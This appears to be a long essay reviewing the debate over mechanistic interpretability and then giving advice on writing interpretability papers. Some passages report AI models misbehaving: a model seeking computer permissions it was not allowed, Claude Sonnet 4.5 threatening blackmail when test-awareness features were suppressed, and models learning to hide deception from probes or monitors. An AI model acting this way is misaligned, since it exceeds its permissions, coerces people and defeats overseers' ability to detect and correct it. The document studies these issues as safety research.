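Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion that April in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems in advanced models, and he set Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. There was far to go by his own numbers. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

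### The pragmatic argument

The argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers have made too little progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks.
2. Partial understanding has already been useful for safety.
3. Research with regular feedback from objective tasks advances faster than research without it.
4. The work should pay off within about ten years.
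5. The next researcher to choose a project should therefore usually choose one grounded in a task that matters for safety.

The team lists obstacles in support of the first premise. Networks can spread superposed features across several layers, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Newer models also sample their own text, hold long conversations and use outside tools, which adds much more computation to explain. Even large SAEs still reconstruct activations imperfectly. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show that the goal is impossible, and the team accepts that it might be achievable with more time and investment.

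For the second premise, the team cites successes such as the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the discovery of planning inside models. Potts was less impressed in August 2025, when he discussed the "extreme sycophancy" of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis did not contribute. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came out less than two months after he wrote this, so he might have viewed interpretability more favourably by the end of the year. But he also wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

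The team explains its successes by dividing what a network computes into a prominent, legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress on the structure but little on the tail. The team is content to leave the tail unexplained, or to put limits on how much it matters.

The team bases its premise about feedback largely on its own experience with SAEs in 2024. It adds that even if AGI is 20 years away, long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps that researchers can check. The team also thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful by then.

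The beliefs the team describes as "load-bearing" are that making AGI go well is the main priority and that work should pay off within about ten years. But the team also says that either belief alone would justify part of the approach, and that it would work in roughly the same way if it had other goals. The premise about feedback seems to matter more than either belief, because someone who rejects it has little reason to organise research around proxy tasks.

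The team grants that undirected exploration may lead to the biggest discoveries, and it wants some people to keep working on full reverse-engineering. It also finds it hard to tell whether too many people are attempting this, which weakens the conclusion about where one more researcher would help most. Many researchers follow their curiosity, but that doesn't mean many are trying to explain a whole network.

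### The ambitious argument

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer adds a line that prints one value, runs the program again, and makes a guess from the result. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect everything at once, which often reveals mistaken assumptions they would never have thought to test. Gao expects this to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is cooperating or that it is only pretending to.

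Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with a case from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to get computer permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it used them to recognise actions it should avoid. The labels may have been accurate, but they didn't show what the model used the features for. A pragmatic researcher could reply that a single quick experiment was enough to discover that this seemingly obvious remedy didn't work.

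Gao also expects full understanding to carry over better to systems unlike today's. He compares using safety methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the bug goes away. Developers who understand why a method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

Gao answers the charge of weak feedback by saying that ambitious work has its own tests, and that nobody is close to a perfect score on them. To test features, researchers write an explanation of when each one activates, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and put the predicted values into the model. If the explanations are good, the model should perform as well as before. To test circuits, they can use causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests Gao knows of, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually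 make them stricter. He admits that this creates poor incentives, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older result.

A test that every method fails can't show which method is better, so for now the useful feedback comes from weaker tests, and wrong explanations are known to pass some of those. The DeepMind team has a different objection. Like Gao, it wants feedback, but it wants to judge ambitious work by what people can do with the results, while Gao's tests measure how well an explanation fits the model.

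A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal of full understanding is coherent. The commenter argued that no person can hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question about it with certainty isn't much easier, because it requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else that would change the answer. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than today's methods, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. Gao had already written that full understanding might be impossible. His plan of passing ever stricter tests doesn't need a precise definition of full understanding, but it also means the two camps differ less than their names suggest.

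### Training a model to hide

Another commenter on Gao's post gave what may be the best safety argument for ambitious work. Many practical methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. If the signal is incomplete, this tends to remove the signal but leave the behaviour.

Suppose a probe detects 90 of every 100 deceptive answers, and developers penalise the model for the answers it flags. Training reduces the detectable answers from 90 to 9 but leaves the 10 undetected ones alone. Deception has fallen by 81%, from 100 answers to 19, but anyone who counts only the flags will think it has fallen by 90%. The probe also now catches only 9 of the 19 deceptive answers, or 47%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that training also makes the undetected kind more common.

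Astral Codex Ten explains how that could happen. If a concept helps a model earn reward during training, and developers penalise the direction that represents it, training can move the concept to another direction, where the model can still use it without the penalty.

The commenter thinks developers can slow this down, for example by using the signal to choose between training methods instead of training on it directly. Full understanding should help more, because developers could find and correct the cause of the behaviour. It might also be harder for a model to evade, but that is a guess, since nobody has a complete explanation of a large model to train against. The commenter likes pragmatic work too, and objects only to the whole field moving to it.

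### Breakthroughs and incremental progress

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo brought up Newton and Darwin in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thinks that choosing projects by tracing a path to impact steers researchers away from important discoveries. He also worries that pragmatic interpretability will drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

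Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind safety researcher whom the post thanks, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will be enough.

Ngo doesn't believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. He distinguishes engineering from science partly by whether researchers would know in advance that a solution will work. He thinks engineering approaches depend on luck and can easily do harm, and he counts mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good. Shah accepts that any such work might backfire but expects it to reduce risk substantially overall.

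Neither of them offers much evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and the example leaves out everyone whose curiosity didn't. Shah doesn't count kinds of progress. A third commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the danger.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied to the DeepMind post with the story of Galileo. Venetian glassmakers were putting lenses to practical use in spectacles when Galileo built a telescope and pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. He found moons orbiting Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to learn something about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and edited the text. The corrected story supports research driven by a deep question, which is easier to defend than following whatever looks interesting.

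Bau's aims also differ from the DeepMind team's. He thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to help people learn from AI, so that they don't stop thinking for themselves. He also wants to use AI to study what thinking is, since researchers can take apart an artificial mind in a way they can't with a human one. A finding that a probe detects lies more efficiently wouldn't advance either aim.

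### Whether the disappointment was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented on the DeepMind post that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems for this reason. He blamed the field's long commitment to it partly on a culture of "genius worship".

He and Laura Hiscott had set out the argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can only absorb an explanation of about a paragraph, or a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If that were possible without losing anything important, nobody would have needed such a large model. An explanation that short has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

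The argument works well against the goal of a short explanation of everything. It is weaker against Gao's debugger, because programmers routinely debug software too long to remember by reading only the part they need. It also applies to the pragmatic team, whose messy tail of heuristics resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's unusual cases. If dangerous behaviour comes from that tail, a team that studies only the legible structure will miss it.

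They also list a decade of disappointments. In a 2023 study, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Other items fit less well, such as saliency maps, which don't count as mechanistic interpretability in Olah's original sense. The list also leaves out successes such as induction heads, so it can't support the claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

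Their alternative is to work from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. This is close to the probing and steering that the DeepMind team now tries first. Potts draws the opposite conclusion from complexity. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

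### Two kinds of score

A critic writing in 2026 called the pragmatic approach a trap. When one project is supposed to both produce understanding and improve a score, the critic expects researchers to favor the score because it is easier to see. Researchers then do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have to compete with methods that don't require it. Projects continue if they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned something from them. The critic wants researchers to choose one aim and say which.

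The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this, since some of its proxy tasks, such as the hidden-goal game, test understanding directly. Such tasks help projects whose insights soon lead to testable predictions, but they help less with work like the early study of cells, which took decades to become useful.

Jacob Steinhardt, whom the DeepMind team also credits, tried to combine the two aims in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* later in December 2025. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that people may be unable to reach full understanding directly. He proposes training an AI assistant on a task, such as predicting the effects of interventions, that it can do well only if it has learned something about another model's internals. In his group's version, one part of the assistant compresses the model's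 activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate part must answer questions about the model's behaviour from this list alone. People can read the list, and the assistant should improve with more data and computing power.

Much of the understanding would then be inside another network that nobody understands. The short list limits this problem, but the second part of the assistant could still use a concept in a way that doesn't match its label. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test, which would at least expose some of these errors.

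### Disagreements of fact and of goal

People in this debate often argue about goals and forecasts at the same time. Evidence could change some of their positions but not others.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could change someone's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Can people fully explain a large model? | Fact | Explanations that pass strict tests on steadily larger models |
| Does dangerous behaviour show up in the parts of a model that are easy to read? | Fact | Audits of models with flaws that nobody planted |
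| Will a method outlast a change in how models work? | Fact | Trying old methods on new kinds of model |
| How soon will the results be needed? | Forecast | Faster or slower AI progress |
| Is understanding worth having if nobody uses it? | Goal | Probably no experiment |
| Should the field mainly serve AI safety? | Goal | Probably no experiment |

Gao and the DeepMind team mostly share a goal, so they disagree largely about the first four questions. Bau would have reason to continue even if he agreed with DeepMind on all four. Potts disagrees with the team on the last question because he wants the field to diversify away from safety.

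Forecasts about dangerous AI systems can also support either aim. A researcher who expects such systems in three years may not have time to finish a programme that might take ten. But if those systems are very different from today's models, practical methods tuned to current ones may fail too. The DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current models, while Gao expects AGI to look very different.

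### What research from 2026 adds

Anthropic's interpretability teams published two large pieces of work in 2026 that bear on whether partial understanding is enough. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation *h* in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They score the pair by

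share explained = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where E is an average over many activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. The score reached 0.6 to 0.8. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and some descriptions contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentioned.

The tool was still useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers into English. AI agents with the tool also found the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour more often than agents without it. They could do so without seeing the model's training data, which rules out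 the text-search shortcut that the DeepMind team had criticised in the earlier auditing game.

This is a success by pragmatic standards, but it wouldn't satisfy Gao. As the critic of pragmatism points out, the method can't show which part of an activation produced which part of a description. The planted flaw also makes the audit easier than a real one. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from a similar tool when they asked about behaviour that nobody had planted.

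The second piece of work, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), began with a scientific question. The researchers looked for something in Claude like the information that people are conscious of and can report. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to use that word later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

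The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. This supports the pragmatic team's hope that a small, legible part of a network carries out much of the important computation. A plan to deceive someone probably takes several steps of reasoning, so it might well pass through the J-space. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had always passed a staged blackmail test, but it sometimes threatened blackmail after the researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional".

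Another experiment shows the limit of that hope. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A well-practised skill can therefore bypass the J-space, and so might a harmful habit that training had made routine.

The project is also some evidence for following curiosity, since a question borrowed from neuroscience led to a monitoring tool within a single paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains invited responses, including from the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the project. Nanda, who also contributed, repeated some of the findings on a model with published weights, so the result doesn't depend only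 on Anthropic's private models. The older programme continues too, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

None of these tools was ready to replace other safeguards by September 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, critics were then accusing OpenAI of weakening GPT-6's written reasoning, and some people suggested relying on interpretability instead if that reasoning became unreliable. Experts in the field answered that interpretability wasn't good enough yet.

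The argument about hiding applies to the J-space too. Dehaene and colleagues report that Anthropic has also developed a way to train the J-space's contents directly, and that this made the model behave better. If developers use such training to remove thoughts of deception, a model might learn to deceive through the nine tenths of its activity outside the J-space, where the new tool wouldn't find it.

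## Writing up and presenting findings

Other people can build on a finding only if they can follow the write-up and check it. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda describes a paper as a narrative, a short technical story made up of one to three specific claims, the evidence for each, and a reason for the reader to care. He keeps the number of claims low because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences of a paper. If the writer doesn't choose those sentences, readers may remember a side detail instead of the main result.

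Nanda breaks down his own paper on modular addition into two claims. The first is that the team fully reverse-engineered one tiny transformer. The evidence comes from its weights, its activations and interventions on both. The second is that the algorithm forms gradually, well before the network's sudden improvement on unseen pairs of numbers. The evidence is a set of measures that track the algorithm during training. Readers had reason to care because that sudden improvement had surprised many people. Nanda admits that the paper was more like two papers squeezed into one page limit, but the claims shared a theme.

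The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026) writes in *How to win a best paper award* that he reads most papers only to learn whether they are useful and what new thing makes them useful. He says that one sentence in a good paper answers both questions, and that the writer's job is to make that sentence easy to find.

Nanda counts a result as new if it should make readers more or less confident in a claim they care about. A careful replication of a shaky experiment therefore counts as new, while showing that a standard method works in a standard setting barely does. Readers often can't tell which parts of a paper are new, so he wants writers to identify them in the introduction. In the Othello work, for example, Li and colleagues had already found that the model represents the board state, so Nanda could take credit only for showing that the representation is linear.

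### The order of work

Nanda starts from the claims and expands them in stages.

1. Write down the claims, why each one matters, and one to three key experiments for each. Explaining the project aloud to someone, then asking them to repeat it back, exposes gaps.
2. Draft the abstract.
3. Outline the paper in bullet points, and cut any point whose loss would do no harm.
4. Write the introduction, which is a longer version of the abstract.
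5. Collect the main results in draft figures, and check whether they support the claims.
6. Write the full draft, then edit it repeatedly.

He recommends asking for comments after every stage. A mentor can respond to a page of bullet points much faster than to eight pages of dense prose, and a writer who learns at the first stage that a claim is unsupported loses little work.

Nanda also suggests spending about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, though he says he is only half joking. He reasons that the effort put into each part should be proportional to the number of people who read it multiplied by the time each spends on it. For example, each part would get 1,000 minutes of attention if 1,000 people read the abstract for one minute, 250 read the introduction for four, 200 studied the figures for five, and 25 read the rest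 for 40.

This advice treats every minute of reading as equally important. Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a session on writing from a course on interpretability, also says that few people read a whole paper, but calls those few the most important readers because they include the reviewers. They are also the most likely to notice a misapplied method. The equal-time advice therefore helps researchers who leave the abstract to the last hour, but it is a poor reason to rush the methods.

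The two guides disagree about how to end a paper as well. Nanda thinks conclusions are often useless, since the introduction should already have explained the point. Bau Lab tells students to end with what the work means and to avoid listing future work, because readers give no credit for experiments that haven't been run.

### The abstract of the refusal paper

Nanda's example abstract is from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which he co-wrote. The paper found that one direction in a chat model's activations strongly influences whether the model refuses a request. The table matches the abstract's eight sentences to the purposes in Nanda's template.

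| Sentence | Purpose | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place the paper with a fact nobody disputes | Developers train chat models to follow harmless requests and refuse harmful ones |
| 2 | Show that something is missing | Researchers understand little about how refusal works inside a model |
| 3 | State the main claim, with a concrete number | A single direction mediates refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters |
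| 4 | Clarify the claim | "Mediates" means that intervening on the direction changes whether the model refuses |
| 5 | Add a claim | The finding has a practical application |
| 6 | Add a claim | The direction helps explain how a known kind of attack works |
| 7 | Give the implication | Current safety training is brittle |
| 8 | Connect it to the wider field | Understanding a model's internals can give practical control over its behaviour |

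A reader new to the project learns the topic from the first sentence and the problem from the second. The third sentence uses a technical word, "mediated", and the fourth explains it by describing what happened in the experiments. Nanda advises giving each idea its own sentence, which makes it easy to see when an abstract contains too many ideas.

The abstract doesn't spell out what was new. Other researchers had already shown that models represent many concepts as directions, and some had tried to show it for refusal. Nanda says the contribution was showing this for an especially interesting concept, with much larger effects and in more models. That comparison belongs in the introduction, where there is room to describe the earlier attempts.

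### How strongly to word a claim

Nanda sorts claims into five grades. He says only that stronger claims need stronger evidence, but the wording of each grade implies what a researcher would have to show.

| Grade | Typical wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | "We found at least one example where X happens" | One trustworthy case |
| Systematic | "X is common" | A fair sample of models, prompts or tasks, including the cases where X didn't happen |
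| Hedged | "There is suggestive evidence that X is true" | Results that favour X over its rivals, and an account of what is missing |
| Narrow | "X is the best method for V and W, if the goal is Y" | A comparison with strong alternatives in V and W, using a good measure of Y |
| Guarantee | "X is always true" | A proof, or a test of every possible case |

His example of an existence proof is self-repair in the indirect-object study, where one model was enough to show that it happens. He lists guarantees only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. Very small networks may be an exception, since Wu and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for some networks that combine permutations.

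The refusal finding can be worded at three strengths:

- **Existence proof:** in at least one chat model, a single direction strongly influences whether the model refuses harmful requests.
- **Systematic:** in popular open chat models, a single direction usually has this influence.
- **Guarantee:** in every language model, all refusal depends on a single direction.

A careful study of one model would support the first version, and results from 13 models are good evidence for the second. No experiment could support the third, because it would have to test every kind of refusal in models that nobody has built yet. The paper's title has no qualifications, so someone who reads only the title could easily take away the third version.

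Later work shows why the missing qualification mattered. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of prompts that models refuse for different reasons. Some prompts were harmful, while others left out necessary information or asked for something the model couldn't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering towards any of them increased refusals by similar amounts, including refusals of harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for the missing information.

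Joad and colleagues call the earlier account incomplete. Their results contradict the claim that refusal has only one direction, but are consistent with the claim that moving along a single direction is enough to control how often a model refuses. They also word their own claim carefully, stating that their interventions test whether the directions are relevant to refusal but don't establish causal mediation. Adding "of harmful requests" to the original title would have prevented much of the misunderstanding.

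### Letting readers check the evidence

A feature may be active on thousands of texts, but a figure in an interpretability paper can show perhaps ten. The paper therefore has to explain how the researchers chose those ten, and ideally show a random sample beside any picked by hand. A useful caption might read: "Ten texts drawn at random from the 500 that most activate this feature. The appendix has ten more from each lower range of activation." The lower ranges matter because a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

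Nanda advises researchers to decide what a reader should learn from a figure before choosing the kind of plot. For a heat map with positive and negative values, he recommends a colour scale that is white at zero. Suppose the patching effects of a model's heads range from −0.1 to 0.6. If the plotting software stretches a red-white-blue scale over that range, white falls at 0.25, and a head with no effect gets a colour meant for negative effects. He also warns against relying on red and green to convey key information, because about 4% of people can't easily tell them apart.

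Readers of a circuit analysis need to know what replaced each removed activation, at which token positions, and how the researchers averaged the results, because Miller and colleagues found that each choice can change the faithfulness score. They also need to know whether the researchers restored clean activations or inserted corrupted ones, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the two measure different quantities. Nanda wants such details included even when they seem trivial to the writer, because some interpretability methods give useless answers when misapplied, and readers can detect this only from the details.

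Releasing the code resolves many of the remaining ambiguities. Nanda recommends checking that it runs on a fresh machine, linking to the model weights and datasets, and providing a notebook that demonstrates the main steps. The notebook lets a sceptical reader try a new prompt in minutes instead of rebuilding the experiment.

### Interactive articles

Olah and Jermyn think researchers rely on summary statistics partly because of their tools for presenting data. A line plot works in almost every science, but it requires researchers to reduce their results to single numbers. Standard plots are also easy to defend, because they look scientific even when they show the wrong measurement. Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability needs custom and often interactive displays, much as early chemists needed custom glassware and often made their own.

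The online journal *Distill* and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread publish articles with interactive figures. Such a figure can let readers select a feature and look through the texts that activate it, so they can test the author's label on examples the author didn't discuss.

An interactive figure lets readers check a claim only if it contains more than the examples the author chose. Readers can draw their own sample from a display of every feature, but not from a display of 50 hand-picked ones. Interactive figures also take time to build and maintain, and conferences review fixed documents. A researcher short of time could print a random sample in the paper and release the remaining examples as a plain data file, which would allow the same check less conveniently.

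### Publishing negative results

Nanda regards failed replications and negative results for promising ideas as valuable contributions, though he concedes that many reviewers don't. His recommended reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, includes *Fact Finding*, in which he, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and others at Google DeepMind tried to understand how a model's MLP layers store facts in superposition. He says plainly that they failed. The same team also published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on harmful requests, which affected what other researchers chose to work on.

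Negative results are hard to interpret because a project can also fail through bad luck or incompetence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a method works. Beginners might fail half the time even with a working method, so their failure should lower the reader's estimate only to 67%. A team that would miss a working method just 5% of the time should lower it to 17%. (Both calculations assume that everyone fails if the method doesn't work.)

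Researchers can earn some of that trust by including a positive control, a case with a known answer where their version of the method works. They can also describe what they tried. Nanda regrets that papers usually leave out this kind of practical knowledge, such as which settings were delicate and what the researchers misunderstood for months. He suggests putting it in an appendix or a blog post, where the standard of proof can be lower.

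### The audit of causal claims

Mechanistic interpretability papers often use causal words such as "mediates" and "circuit". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that causal interpretations often go beyond the evidence. They say that observations support only claims that a component is associated with a behaviour, and that interventions support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. To conclude that a particular mechanism produces the behaviour, a researcher needs further assumptions, which statisticians call identification assumptions.

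Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on these assumptions in either of their two audits. One coder examined ten papers for the first, and two coders assessed 30 for the second using only titles, abstracts and publication details. None of the ten included what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, although three included a partial check of how sensitive their conclusions were.

The second audit checked only abstracts, so it can show that they rarely mention these assumptions, but not that the papers omit them from a section of the main text. The first audit used the main text, but it relied on a single coder and a small, hand-picked sample. Lin and Liu also describe the indirect-object study as patching 10 heads, when its circuit alone has 26. They released their notes on each paper, so others can challenge the individual judgements.

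The two coders often disagreed, too. On how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's κ adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance, here about 42%:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance alone would give 0. Lin and Liu argue that the low figure supports their case, because coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. Low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little to judge. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

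Their distinction between validating a mechanism and identifying it doesn't depend on these counts. Validation measures what changes when researchers intervene, while identification requires a reason to think the change is evidence for one mechanism over another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many circuits in their XOR network that pass validation with a perfect score, so a perfect score can't show which one the network uses.

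### A disclosure template for activation patching

Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, how they identified the mechanism. They also want a numbered section in the main text that lists each assumption, the evidence for it, what would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it were false. They name three assumptions for activation patching. The table applies these to the indirect-object circuit, using checks that other researchers developed.

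| Assumption | What would count against it | What the paper could still claim if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness: the 26 heads include every route by which the model finds the name | Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model has very different effects | These heads are part of the mechanism |
| Pathway exclusivity: patching doesn't activate a dormant route | The patch works through a direction that earlier components don't normally write to | The model can produce the answer this way, but may not normally do so |
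| Metric sufficiency: the logit difference captures the behaviour | The difference changes only because the wrong name's logit falls | The heads affect the choice between two names, but may not help the model predict the right one |

The original study already contained the evidence on the first assumption. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose differences between the circuit and the model, and found sets that exposed large ones. A disclosure section would have put that result next to the claim it limits.

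Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections will become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to watch for it. The first column is easy to copy from another paper, but the last is harder to fake because researchers have to write down the weaker claim they would be left with. Papers that make no causal claim are exempt, which might encourage some authors to drop words like "mediates", and that would often be an improvement.

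### Whether a narrative invites overclaiming

Nanda concedes that researchers who set out to tell a good story have a motive to leave out results that spoil it, and he calls ignoring such results one of the main traps of his approach. To avoid this, he tells researchers to assume they have made a mistake and look for it, and to ask how all the evidence could be true while the claim is false. He also advises them to list the ways readers might overreact to the result, show the work to experienced colleagues, and run new experiments on any weakness they find. In the paper, they should discuss the limitations at length and mark which analyses they did after making the claim.

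These safeguards mostly depend on the people who have a motive to overclaim. Nanda was very confident in his account of how networks combine permutations and had several kinds of evidence for it, but other researchers found a different algorithm. Looking harder for mistakes might not have helped, because he would have had to think of the other explanation himself.

Nanda accepts that the sentence stating the main contribution in an abstract will have to lose nuance. But he also expects many people to stop reading after the abstract, so they won't see the nuance that the paper restores later. Lin and Liu's rule, by contrast, requires the abstract to show what kind of claim the paper makes. A few words about scope, such as the number of models or the kind of request, usually satisfy both.

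The incentives around publication make candour harder. Nanda says that the competent researchers whose opinions matter most respect a paper more when it admits its limits, but he isn't sure whether such admissions help or hurt its chances of publication. Bau Lab warns that reviewers often reject original papers over a flaw that is easy to point out, even an unimportant one, while accepting duller papers with no obvious flaws. Nanda advises the people he supervises to do the best science they can, adapt the paper for the conference near the end, and reverse any changes that made it worse before posting it publicly. The conference version still contains those changes.

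When outsiders can check a result themselves, they don't have to rely on the author's candour. Stander and colleagues found their rival explanation by training the same kind of network and looking at the raw values of individual neurons. They could do this because the networks were small and the task was easy to reproduce. For a large model with private weights, readers have only the examples, code and measurements that its developer chooses to release.
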